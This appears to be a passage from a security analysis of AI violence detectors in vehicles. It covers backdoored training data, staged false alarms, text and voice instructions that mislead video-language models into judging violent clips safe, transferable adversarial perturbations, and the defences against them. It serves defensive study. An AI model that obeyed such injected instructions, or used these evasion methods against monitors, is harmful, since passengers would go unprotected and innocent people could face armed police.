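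The trigger can be a sticker, a faint pattern spread across the whole picture, a geometric distortion or a natural-looking item such as glasses, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). A passenger could wear the glasses, but adding a faint pattern or distortion would usually require access to the video feed.

Attackers can also choose how to label the poisoned examples. In a dirty-label attack, they add the trigger to violent clips and label them harmless. In a clean-label attack, every label remains plausible, and the attacker alters the clips to influence the features the model learns. A check by hand, like the one Zeidan and colleagues made of their generated clips, would probably catch the wrong labels in a dirty-label attack but could easily miss a clean-label one.

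*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) cites a clean-label attack on video classifiers that used a universal trigger, a single pattern computed to work on many clips. Violence detectors are usually video classifiers, so the same method might work on them. The paper also cites a backdoor that made object detectors for driving and surveillance completely ineffective. In a design like the Minho prototype, a backdoor that stopped the person detector from finding a passenger could keep the violence model from starting.

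No published study seems to have measured how many poisoned clips it would take to plant a backdoor in a cabin detector. But each contributor to a small dataset has a lot of influence. If the eight people in the Minho team's training recordings acted in four fixed pairs and each pair recorded equally often, one dishonest pair would have supplied a quarter of the training clips. A similar weakness could arise by accident if an actor wore a distinctive hat only in the harmless scenes.

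Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to expose a backdoor, because a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one if no test clip contains the trigger. Developers can inherit a backdoor by starting from a published network whose parameters someone has tampered with, even if their own footage is all clean.

### Between the vehicle and the reviewer

An alert usually has to leave the vehicle by radio. In a modern bus fleet, according to Yuan and Yu, an onboard router collects data from the cameras and other systems and sends it over the mobile network to the city and its suppliers.

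The effect of blocking the vehicle's link to the operator depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the operator's servers, losing the link stops detection. If it runs in the vehicle, it can still detect an assault, but nobody outside will know unless the vehicle can respond by itself. A jammer that blocked the vehicle's mobile connection might also block the victim's phone, which would be the best way to get help when the detector fails. The operator cannot treat every lost connection as an attack, because vehicles also lose signal in tunnels and underground car parks.

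A slow connection may mislead the reviewer more than a lost one. Live video needs far more bandwidth than an alert, so a weak link might deliver the alert but freeze the video. The reviewer could then see two calm passengers from half a minute earlier and dismiss a correct alert. In vehicles, the findings of Mumcu and colleagues are most likely to apply to the link to the reviewer, because a cable protects the video only on its way to the model. However, they tested a home camera on Wi-Fi, and a mobile network may behave differently.

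An attacker could also alter an alert instead of blocking it. According to SecurityWeek, Yu and Wang described a theoretical scenario in which a false GPS position could delay the emergency services after a bus accident. A false position in a violence alert would have the same effect. A bus driver could correct the address over the radio, but in a robotaxi only the passengers could correct it, and they may not know which street they are on.

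## Can an attacker set off a false alarm?

A passenger can probably set off a false alarm without any technical skill, by acting out a fight. An induced false alarm is an alert that someone causes on purpose when no violence is taking place. The attacker can stage a scene in front of the camera, play a recording of violence in the cabin, or inject a signal somewhere between the camera and the reviewer. Nobody seems to have documented a deliberate case in a vehicle with a violence detector. But armed police have confronted teenagers over a toy gun in a robotaxi and, in a separate incident, over a crisp packet outside a school. Both incidents give some idea of what a hoaxer could cause.

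### Staged scenes

Two friends can pretend to fight, or one of them can hold up a replica gun. Researchers have in effect already measured how well a pretend fight works, because actors performed every violent scene in MoLa InCar. TSM flagged 98.9% of those violent clips, while SlowFast flagged 58% of the ones in *Bus Violence*. Even at the lower rate, a hoaxer who kept up the act for five clips would have about a 99% chance of at least one alert if the results were independent (1 − 0.42⁵ ≈ 0.99). The results are not independent, but the hoaxer can vary the performance until the system raises an alert.

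Better image recognition would prevent some accidental false alarms, such as those from a crisp packet or a hug. It would help much less against a good replica gun, because the image may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a real one. A mock fight differs from a real one mainly in that both people have agreed to it. A model could look for laughter or relaxed faces, but a hoaxer can hide these signs, and some attackers laugh. A model trained only on acted violence also has no examples of real assaults from which to learn the difference.

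An operator would not want a detector that ignored anything resembling play, because an attacker could then hide an assault by making it look like horseplay. A robber can also threaten someone with a replica as effectively as with a real gun.

### Recordings and injected signals

A phone or tablet showing a fight might also trigger an alert, perhaps by accident when a passenger is watching an action film. There appear to be no published tests of this in a cabin. The closest evidence comes from the MAN bus, where a model for detecting people also drew boxes around pictures of people.

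A screen is still a less convincing fake than a live performance. If it takes up a tenth of the picture's width and height, it covers 1% of the area and is about 22 pixels across after a model shrinks each frame to 224 by 224 pixels. If it fills the picture, a reviewer should notice at once that it shows strangers in another place.

Recorded screams would not affect software that receives no sound, as would be the case on an ordinary Waymo trip. They might fool a staff member who has opened a call to the cabin and hears what sounds like a struggle but cannot see it clearly on camera.

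An attacker needs access to the equipment or the network to inject a signal, as with the slowed video that caused false alarms in Mumcu and colleagues' tests. An intruder who could forge the alert would not need violent footage, but a reviewer who opened the real live video would see no violence in the cabin.

### A toy gun in San Mateo and a rifle in San Francisco

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, two 15-year-old boys rode through San Mateo in a Waymo, drinking alcohol and firing a toy gun that shoots water beads. A Waymo representative called the police. In KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026), police spokesperson Jeanine Luna said the company reported a black firearm that recoiled, and said the boys raised and lowered it, passed it back and forth and hid it from passers-by.

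The Waymo operator told the boys that the car was having problems and disabled it in a shopping-centre car park. Luna told NPR that officers made a high-risk stop because the police had received a call that people who might be drunk were shooting a "firearm" from a moving vehicle. About half a dozen officers ordered the boys out and searched the car. They found the toy and an open container of alcohol, and released the boys to their parents without arresting them.

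The report was partly correct, since the boys were shooting at things from a moving car and the beads can injure people. The mistake was about whether the gun was real, which is hard to judge through a cabin camera. The police said in a statement that toy guns are a danger "especially to an untrained eye" (ABC News, *Waymo calls police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns*, 2026). Watching closely did not correct the error, and the recoil, if anything, made the report more convincing.

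Shortly before 4 a.m. on 3 September, Waymo stopped another of its cars, in San Francisco, and alerted the emergency services. Police again made a high-risk stop. This time they found a loaded AR-style rifle and took a boy and a girl into custody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026). If Waymo had decided after the San Mateo incident, two months earlier, to treat apparent guns as toys, it would have let this car go.

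Neither case was an attack, because nothing suggests that any of the riders wanted to attract the police. But Waymo and the police responded to the toy much as they did to the rifle, so a hoaxer with a replica could expect a similar response.

Software's role is unclear in both cases. In San Mateo, staff watched and spoke to the teenage riders, but police accounts differ on whether the car or an employee monitoring its cameras first noticed them. Los Cerritos Community News' *Robotaxi Becomes Robocop* (2026) gives both versions. Both could be true if software flagged the ride and the employee then looked.

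In San Francisco, Waymo's spokesperson said that the company acted after "detecting" a violation involving a firearm, which could refer to software, staff or both. MundoNow's *Two Minors Arrested in Waymo Robotaxi With “Ghost Gun” and Marijuana* (2026) reports that employees stopped the car remotely. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did Waymo's Sensors Detect a Ghost Gun and Alert Authorities?* (2026) attributes the detection to the car's monitoring system, but adds that the authorities have not explained how it identified the gun. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how easily a detector mistakes a toy for a weapon, although they are good evidence of how people respond to an apparent one.

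### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

A false alarm at a school in Maryland left a much fuller record of how people responded to the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools uses a system called Omnilert to search images from its security cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old who had a packet of Doritos and was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

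People reviewed the alert twice within two minutes and reached different conclusions. Omnilert says in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that its staff checked the image and forwarded it to the school district within seconds. The district's safety staff then cancelled the alert. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

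| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 p.m. | The police dispatch officers (according to the lawsuit) |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

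Under the district's procedure, only the safety staff could validate an alert and notify the police. Others received alerts for information, and one of them started a police response by another route. The Baltimore Banner reported that the state's inspector general for education counted 15 recipients, 10 of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in could make someone overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

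The message may also have become more certain as people passed it on. The principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. If so, that doubt was lost before officers set out to find a person with a weapon. The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it properly before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on the lawsuit, which the students filed in November 2026.

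Accounts differ on what caused the false alarm. An Omnilert spokesperson said it was the way light fell on the packet, along with other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. On either account, a hoaxer may not need a realistic replica gun to set off an alarm.

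The case also shows that an attacker who triggers a false alert could succeed even if the reviewer correctly rejects it. If a robotaxi operator copied its alerts to local managers or the police, they could act on an alert after it was cancelled in the same way.

### Who gets hurt

The most serious danger is that armed officers confront someone who has done nothing wrong. The Kenwood students say that police ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that officers detained all four but searched only one. According to the lawsuit, an officer told them, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". The grandfather of the student the software had flagged told The Baltimore Banner that, a month later, the student was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting.

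The students are Black, and the grandfather questioned whether the principal would have called for help if they had been white. The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which reacts to objects and not to a person's race. That finding doesn't settle the grandfather's question, which was about the principal's decision after the software's alert.

In a shared vehicle, a hoaxer can draw a stranger into the same police stop or leave them stranded at the roadside at night. The way staff stop the car may add to the danger. In San Mateo, the riders thought the car had a fault, and Luna pointed out that they were free to get out before the police arrived. An innocent passenger who believed the same thing might step out holding a phone just as officers arrived looking for a gun.

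Repeated false alarms may also lead people to take real ones less seriously. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of Omnilert alerts in Baltimore County required a call to the police, according to the inspector general. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day, though he represents one side of the case.

Baltimore City's schools use a different system, Evolv, which scans people as they come in. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts, nearly all for things like laptops and drinks cans. By the time of the report, the scanners had found one BB gun that school year. Someone who checks bags under those conditions has good reason to expect the next alert to be false too.

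Whether people start ignoring alerts is less certain. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports officers' remarks, quoted in the lawsuit, that suggest they were already tired of false alerts from Omnilert, yet they had still arrived with guns drawn. An operator might also react to repeated hoaxes by raising the alert threshold, which would make the system miss more real threats. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, but a system designed this way is also easier to set off on purpose.

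### How a few extra alerts can delay a real one

Suppose one reviewer handles 20 alerts an hour and spends two minutes on each, for a total of 40 minutes. If hoaxers add 15 alerts an hour, the reviewer has 70 minutes of work every hour. The backlog grows by five alerts an hour, so after two hours a real alert waits about 20 minutes, longer than many robotaxi rides. If the hoaxes then stop, the reviewer needs another hour to catch up.

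Waiting times increase well before the reviewer runs out of time, because alerts do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and every review takes exactly two minutes, queueing theory gives the average wait in minutes as

W = ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that alerts take up.

| Induced alerts per hour | All alerts per hour | Share of time in use | Average wait |
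|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 25 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 7 | 27 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 15 | 35 | 117% | Keeps growing |

Seven induced alerts an hour can raise the average wait from two minutes to nine if they continue for long enough. Real reviews would vary in length, which would make the waits even longer.

Flooding a large operator with staged scenes would be difficult. Ten reviewers, each with the same workload as the reviewer in the example, could together handle 100 more alerts an hour. If each hoax ended a ride, the attackers would also need a new booking for every alert. A remote intruder who could forge alerts from many vehicles would not need to stage scenes or book rides. A small bus company with one person on duty at night is more vulnerable, since a few passengers could keep that person busy while an accomplice robbed someone on another bus.

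### Compared with a hoax call

A hoaxer can send armed police to a vehicle without using a detector, by calling the emergency services and claiming that a passenger has a gun. Police may respond to an unsupported report, as they did at Paul Laurence Dunbar High School in Baltimore in February 2026. At around 11:30 a.m., a student reported seeing someone with a weapon, according to WOLB's *Dunbar High Lockdown Lifted After False Gun Report, Early Dismissal* (2026), and the school went into lockdown until about 1 p.m. while officers searched it. They found no gun and determined that the report was false, though the student may have made an honest mistake.

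The detector helps a hoaxer mainly by making the hoax more credible. The police hear from a company that appears to have seen the weapon, knows where the vehicle is and can hold it there until they arrive. The hoaxer also doesn't have to lie to a dispatcher and can claim afterwards to have been joking. Proving that someone waved a toy gun in order to bring the police may be harder than proving that they made a false report.

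On the other hand, a passenger who stages a scene has to be in the vehicle when the police arrive and is the person most likely to face their guns, whereas a hoax caller can target someone else's home from another city. Investigators can also trace the booking and review a recording of the staged scene, though neither is likely to deter drunk teenagers.

The camera can also help expose a hoax call. If a caller claims that two passengers are fighting in a robotaxi, the operator can check the live video. The video is less useful when the caller claims that someone has a gun, because the gun could be hidden in a bag.

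## Does a video-language model change the risk?

A video-language model gives an attacker new ways to mislead a detector, some as simple as a written sign, but it also recognises violence in scenes where a conventional classifier fails. Some of the evidence for the benefits comes from vehicles. Zeidan and colleagues tested their model on real and generated clips of car cabins, but not against an attacker. The attack studies below all used general video or still images, and nobody seems to have published an attack on a video-language model that analyses a vehicle's interior.

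### From frames to a sentence

In InternVideo2-Chat, the model that Zeidan and colleagues adapted, a large video encoder trained on general video turns the 16 sampled frames into tokens, which are lists of numbers that describe parts of the picture. A smaller network called a Q-Former extracts the most relevant features from these tokens. A projection layer converts the features into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the written question and answers "Yes" or "No", followed by a sentence of explanation.

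A classifier such as TSM takes no question as input and has two fixed outputs, violent and non-violent. It learns what counts as violence entirely from the labels on its training clips, so a developer who wants it to cover harassment has to collect new examples and retrain it. With a video-language model, the developer can first try changing the question. *Scalable Object Detection in the Car Interior With Vision Foundation Models* (2025) draws a similar contrast between conventional detectors of objects in cabins, which recognise only the categories in their training data, and models that link pictures to language, which can recognise others.

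This flexibility comes with three weaknesses. Because the model has learned to connect pictures with words, text in view of the camera may influence its output. The model needs so much computing power that developers give it only a few frames, so it may miss violence that happens between them. Developers also tend to reuse published encoders, which an attacker can download and use to design an attack.

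### Words in the picture

Many of these models use an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. When researchers stuck a handwritten label on an object, CLIP, a well-known encoder of this kind, classified the object as whatever was written on the label. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes that experiment and also reports the results of *SCAM* (2025), a collection of photographs of real scenes containing misleading text. The text reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 models. One stage of InternVideo2's training also matches video with text, so it may have the same weakness.

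Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on video in *When Text Hijacks Vision*. They built a set of 6,057 samples from three public collections and asked models four-option multiple-choice questions about them. In some samples, they added text contradicting the video to every frame. For example, a video of a person securing wooden beams carried text about cutting metal. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly despite contradictory text.

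| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.6% | 34.7% | 15.7% |

The smallest model scored 15.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the text steered it towards particular wrong answers. The table does not show how much of each model's error the text caused, because the models would have answered some questions wrongly anyway. The exact figures may also be unreliable, because the paper prints almost the same row of results for one of its other models on two different collections, apparently by mistake.

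*QuISE* (2026) distinguishes text that gives the model false evidence about the scene, such as a misleading label, from text that tells it what to answer or sets it a different task. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, tested both approaches in speech. They added a synthetic voice to harmful videos and asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that processes sound as well as pictures, whether each video was harmful. It flagged 26.16% of them without the voice, 20.41% when the voice spoke a few reassuring keywords, and 8.04% when the voice called the video safe and told the model how to answer. The same sentence also made the model flag fewer harmless videos, so it pushed answers towards "harmless" in general. The model was a poor detector even without the voice, and a better one might be less affected.

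Stronger models resist misleading on-screen text better, but they don't resist it well on every task. Chen and Ghadiyaram added such text to videos and tested whether models could recognise what the videos showed. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer 50.34% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.53%. On WorldSense, a set of harder questions about sound and pictures together, the rates were 73.22% and 41.01%, though Gemini chose the attacker's answer on about 10% of those questions without an attack. Deciding whether a struggle is an assault may be closer to WorldSense than to the easier test, so an operator can take little reassurance from the 1.53% rate.

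A passenger could attempt this attack with a sign, without a copy of the model or access to the video feed. Unlike a covered lens, a sign leaves the picture bright, so it would not trigger a check for a dark camera. But Qi and colleagues added their text digitally, so it stayed sharp in every frame. In a cabin, a sign has to stay in view and remain legible after the software shrinks the picture, which is difficult during a struggle. *Not What You Asked For* cites an attack that worked with text placed in physical scenes, though that attack did not involve cabins or violence. A reviewer would probably notice a suspicious sign, but if the sign prevents the alert, the reviewer may never open the video.

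Spoken instructions can affect the detector only if it uses sound. If it does, any passenger can speak them, or a phone can play a recording of them.

### Gaps between frames

A model that samples only a few frames can easily miss brief violence. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced four seconds of ordinary videos with violent footage at a random point, then asked five open models whether the video contained violence. The models answered no in 95% to 100% of cases, although any human viewer would have seen it.

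The team attributes much of this to sampling. If a model takes 16 frames from a two-minute video, the frames are about 8 seconds apart, and a four-second clip can fall between them. But a clip placed at random would fall between frames only about half the time. In many of the other cases, the model must have received at least one violent frame and still answered no.

Two further tests support that reading. In one, the team blended violent footage into every frame at half strength, and the models still missed it in 90% to 100% of cases. In the other, they played it in a corner, at a fifth of the frame's width and height, and the models missed it in 96% to 100%. Cao and colleagues give two reasons. Many models save computing power by merging neighbouring tokens, sometimes to a quarter of the original number, which blurs small details. The language model may also give too little weight to the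 visual information that remains.

The sampling gap is much smaller in the design by Zeidan and colleagues. Sixteen frames spread over a violent clip of about 7 seconds are less than half a second apart. Covering a minute in 7-second clips means running the model eight or nine times. An operator could save computing power by giving the model the whole minute at once, but the sixteen frames would then be nearly 4 seconds apart, long enough for a passenger to show a knife and put it away.

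A cabin also differs from the test in ways that help the detector. The inserted footage showed unrelated people in another place, whereas a real assault involves the same passengers who are in view before and after it, perhaps visibly distressed. An attacker cannot tell when the software will take a frame, and a long struggle will appear in many frames. The result for small pictures matters more on a bus, where a fight at the far end may fill only a few per cent of the image.

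### Perturbations that carry over from public encoders

Zeidan and colleagues trained only the later stages of InternVideo2 and left its encoder and Q-Former unchanged. As with other detectors built on a public backbone, an attacker who guessed which model they used could therefore compute a perturbation on exact copies of those two stages.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, showed that an attacker can fool a video-language model by using a different, public model to prepare the attack. They used gradient methods on BLIP-2, an open model for still images, to alter frames so that the outputs of its encoder and Q-Former differed as much as possible from those for the original frames. They did not know which frames another model would sample, so they copied each perturbation onto the neighbouring frames.

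The team then tested the altered videos on four video-language models that had not been used to compute the perturbations. On MSVD-QA, a standard set of questions about short videos, the attack caused wrong answers to an average of 57.98% of the questions that the models had previously answered correctly. The rate for individual models ranged from 45.54% to 74.91%. An earlier method computed on CLIP averaged 35.80%. When the perturbations were not copied to neighbouring frames, the new attack's rate fell to 32.65%, so an unknown frame-sampling pattern gives some protection against attacks that are not designed to handle it.

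As with the flicker attack, any wrong answer counted as a success, so these rates don't directly measure how often assaults would be missed. The perturbation could also change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness steps out of 255, several times the limit in Shumilin's tests on violent photographs.

Attacks probably transfer more easily between models that share an encoder. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) found that attacks on still images transferred better between models with the same type of visual encoder. Keeping the whole model private does not rule out transfer. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports success rates of up to 97% on still images against the commercial models GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One version of its attack relied on the target's responses, and another used only an open model. All these perturbations still require access to the video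 feed.

### What the model may gain

The strongest argument for a video-language model is that the one Zeidan and colleagues tested recognised violence in unfamiliar scenes far more often than TSM did. They suggest that training with language helps the model learn what violence means and depend less on vigorous movement. If so, an assailant should find it harder to evade detection by limiting movement. However, the two models also differ in size and pretraining data, so the comparison does not show that language caused the difference.

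The written explanation may help a reviewer. A sentence such as "The passenger on the left is punching the other" shows where to look and takes seconds to check. But the model produces its yes or no first, so the explanation cannot have contributed to that decision and may not give the real reason for it. The explanation can also be wrong. When Cao and colleagues asked for details of the violence or crime that a model had correctly reported, it got the time wrong in every example they published. One assault occurred 75 seconds into a video of less than three minutes, but the model placed it after the 102-minute mark. Many descriptions did not match the harmful footage at all. A reviewer who trusted such a description could dismiss a correct alert.

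A model that uses context might also distinguish play from assault, and so make fewer mistakes with celebrations like those that caused errors in Gallo's bus detector. A video-language model can be given a question that mentions play, but its answer may still be wrong. Benschop, Dauwels and van Gemert (2026), in *Assessing Situational and Spatial Awareness of VLMs with Synthetically Generated Video*, made pairs of computer-generated videos that differed only slightly, one violent and one harmless. Recent models, with no extra training for the task, did only slightly better than chance.

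InternVideo2-Chat did much better on MoLa InCar without training on violence clips. But the acted fights in that dataset differ from the harmless scenes in many ways, so a model can tell them apart without detecting what distinguishes a playful shove from an aggressive one. An operator who wants fewer false alarms from horseplay would need to test the model on clips of it.

### Unfamiliar scenes and deliberate attacks

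High accuracy on new footage does not show that a model can resist an attacker. Zeidan and colleagues chose their generated clips for variety, whereas an attacker looks for the particular input that makes the model fail. Suppose one in a million small variations of a violent clip fooled the model. A test on 332 violent clips, each with one random variation, would have about a 0.03% chance of including such a failure, but an attacker with the model's gradients could find one with little searching.

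Better generalisation can help a hoaxer, because a detector that recognises more forms of violence will also recognise more forms of staged violence. The video-language model flagged nearly all the generated clips labelled violent, although they showed no real violence. TSM would not have flagged most of them, but only because it would also have missed similar real assaults.

### Generated video as training data and as a fake

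Generated video gives developers examples that would be difficult or unethical to record. Zeidan and colleagues wrote descriptions of 29 actions based on those in MoLa InCar and used a script to combine them at random with different camera positions and pairs of passengers. They also added noise to make the training clips look more like real camera footage. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) instead builds the cabin as a three-dimensional computer model, to test vision-language models before a vehicle's interior exists. It varies the passengers' size and pose, the lighting and the car itself.

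The same tools make fake footage easier to make. An intruder who can already replace the camera feed no longer needs actors to fake a fight, or a recording of an earlier ride to hide a real one. Wan2.2, the generator in the DFKI study, is open source, so its developer cannot stop this use by closing the user's account.

Fooling a reviewer as well is harder, because the footage has to match the real ride, and the study's short clips show invented passengers. Starting the generator from a real picture of the cabin might solve part of that problem, but long, consistent scenes would still be difficult to generate. The DFKI team found that Wan2.2 often needed very detailed descriptions to show a believable reaction from the victim, but this matters less to an intruder who only wants to show two people sitting quietly.

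No published study seems to have tested generated footage as an attack on a vehicle's detector. The video-language model had high recall on clips from a public generator, even though it had never trained on generated footage, which suggests that fake violence could fool the software. An operator could use another vision-language model to check whether footage is generated, but *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) found that text in an image can mislead models on that question too.

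## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool with computed perturbations, has the best published evidence of any defence. But few passengers could carry out such an attack. A passenger is much more likely to cover the lens or act out a fight, and the defences against these attacks are simpler: another sensor, a check that the camera can still see, and a person who reviews the video before anyone calls the police. Hardly anyone has tested these defences in a vehicle, so the case for them is based mostly on reasoning about how they work and on simple arithmetic.

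### Training on attacked video

In adversarial training, a developer trains the detector on clips that already contain an attacker's perturbations. The aim is to solve

min over Θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(V + δ, Y) ]

Θ stands for the model's weights, V for a training video, Y for its labels and L for the loss. The part in brackets describes the attacker, who looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss the most while keeping every value within ε. The developer then adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small.

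Finding the exact perturbation that maximises the loss is impractical, so Nafez and colleagues approximate it in their defence, FrameShield, with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Each weight update during training then takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one. The finished detector runs as fast as before because the network is no larger.

Surveillance footage complicates this, because most collections label only whole videos as normal or abnormal. Training then compares the label with the highest frame score in the video. If three frames score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, the loss depends only on the 0.90, so the training attack changes only that frame. The model learns to resist perturbations in its highest-scoring frames, but a real attacker would lower the 0.85 as well. A model trained this way had an AUROC under attack of between 26% and 37% on three datasets,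 still worse than guessing. FrameShield, which uses a label for every short chunk of video, scored between 76% and 87% on the same datasets.

The team obtains those labels in two ways. It first trains a detector normally and runs it on the abnormal training videos, labelling each 16-frame chunk as abnormal if it scores above 0.5. Many of these labels are wrong because the detector is poor at finding the abnormal moment, so the team also makes artificial anomalies from normal videos. Software finds a prominent object, heavily distorts a rectangle around it and moves the distorted patch along a curved path from frame to frame. These labels are exact because the software sets the distortion's position. Within the abnormal videos of UCF-Crime, the score under attack was 15.4% with the estimated labels alone, 39.4% with the artificial anomalies alone and 53.4% with both.

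The table compares FrameShield's network after ordinary training and after adversarial training. The last column covers only videos that contain something abnormal.

| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked | Adversarial, attacked, abnormal videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 98.6% | 8.0% | 97.1% | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| ShanghaiTech | 97.4% | 5.4% | 89.5% | 87.1% | 61.9% |
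| TAD | 93.4% | 7.4% | 85.1% | 77.2% | 30.0% |
| UCF-Crime | 87.8% | 9.3% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 53.4% |
| MSAD | 86.3% | 8.6% | 78.9% | 76.2% | 60.2% |
| Average | 92.7% | 7.7% | 86.2% | 80.1% | 59.4% |

The paper's abstract gives an average improvement under attack of 71.0% in overall AUROC, but its introduction gives "near 53%" overall and 68.5% within abnormal videos. The abstract's figure matches the results. FrameShield's average of 80.1% is 71.0 percentage points above the 9.1% of MGFN, the best undefended detector with results on all five datasets. The 53% figure fits the abnormal videos instead, where FrameShield leads such detectors by 50 to 55 points. The introduction's two labels therefore seem to be swapped, although 68.5% does not quite match either set of results.

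The smaller gain is more relevant to a vehicle, where the detector has to pick out the violent moment. Under attack, FrameShield does this barely better than guessing on UCF-Crime and worse than guessing on TAD, a collection of traffic videos.

### What adversarial training costs

Training took about 34 hours on two high-end gaming graphics cards, and the team used only half of UCF-Crime to save computing power. The bigger drawback is the 6.5-point drop in the average clean score, because it affects every ride, attacked or not.

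AUROC does not convert directly into recall, but an invented example shows how this could matter. Suppose that ordinary training gives a recall of 80% on assaults without adversarial perturbations and zero on assaults with them, while adversarial training gives 74% and 70%. Adversarial training then catches more assaults overall only if more than about 8% of them involve perturbations. No evidence suggests that perturbations are nearly that common.

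Developers can choose a version of FrameShield that does better on clean video but resists attacks less well. Training it with a different loss, called TRADES, raised its clean score on UCF-Crime from 80.2% to 82.4% but lowered its score under attack from 78.7% to 67.1%.

The protection also covers only very small changes. The attacks in the table changed each value by at most half a brightness step, and training against larger changes failed. On ShanghaiTech, even with correct labels for every frame, training against changes of up to one step reduced the score on unattacked video from 98.1% to 68.1%. Adversarial training of this kind therefore gives no reason to expect protection against a bright flickering lamp or a printed shirt.

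One advantage of cabin datasets is that developers may not need to estimate labels, since each clip in MoLa InCar has its own. On ShanghaiTech, FrameShield scored 95.4% on clean video and 90.1% under attack with correct frame labels, compared with 89.5% and 87.1% with estimated labels.

Switching to a video-language model is not a substitute for adversarial training. Nafez and colleagues attacked two such detectors, and scores on UCF-Crime fell from 88.9% to 14.2% for Holmes-VAU and from 80.3% to 18.7% for LAVAD. Adversarial training may do little for a video-language model if the developer adapts only its later stages, as Zeidan and colleagues did. In the FrameShield tests, two older detectors built on a fixed, pretrained encoder scored no more than 22% under attack even after adversarial training. The team attributes this partly to the encoder, which could not adapt.

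### Adding a different kind of sensor

A coat over a camera does not affect a sensor on the other side of the cabin, so where the sensors sit matters as much as what they measure. The Minho team mounted its sensors together at the rear-view mirror, where one coat could cover them all.

A thermal camera records heat, so darkness and coloured light hardly affect it, and a pattern printed on a shirt largely disappears because the ink is as warm as the cloth. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each point. It works well in uneven light and produces little data when nobody moves, but a flickering lamp could fill its output with false movement. A depth sensor measures the distance to each surface, usually with its own infrared light, so a printed pattern appears flat.

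In *Fusion Object Detection and Action Recognition to Predict Violent Action*, the TSM model reached 98.3% accuracy with colour video, 97.3% with an event camera and 95.0% with a thermal camera. Without pretraining on other video, accuracy was still 97.3% with colour but fell to about 88% with the event camera and 87% with the thermal camera. The paper gives no violence score for depth. The scenes were acted and nobody tried to fool the model, so the results show that thermal and event cameras can detect violence in a car, but not that they resist deception.

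Each extra sensor adds hardware and another data stream to process. Thermal and depth images usually reveal less of a passenger's face than colour images do, so an operator could give passengers some privacy by relying on them more.

A disagreement between two sensors can be a warning even when neither gives a clear sign of violence. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest checking for differences between visible and thermal video. If the colour camera finds one passenger and the thermal camera finds two, someone may be hiding from the head count, and the system should start the violence model or alert a reviewer.

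Sound can reveal an assault hidden behind a seat or under a coat. *Event‑Level Acoustic Emergency Detection to Support Operator Awareness in Public Transport* (Pant and Schmalfuss, 2026) describes a detector with two stages. The first learns to reproduce normal cabin noise and flags any sound it reproduces badly. The second labels the flagged sound as human distress, crying, breaking glass or a siren. The first stage separated normal from unusual sounds well, with an AUROC of 97.0%. The second had an F-measure of only 59.6%, and crying was hard to detect in noise. The tests used artificial scenes, with emergency sounds laid over recordings from buses, trams, metros and cars, so the detector could perform worse on a real ride.

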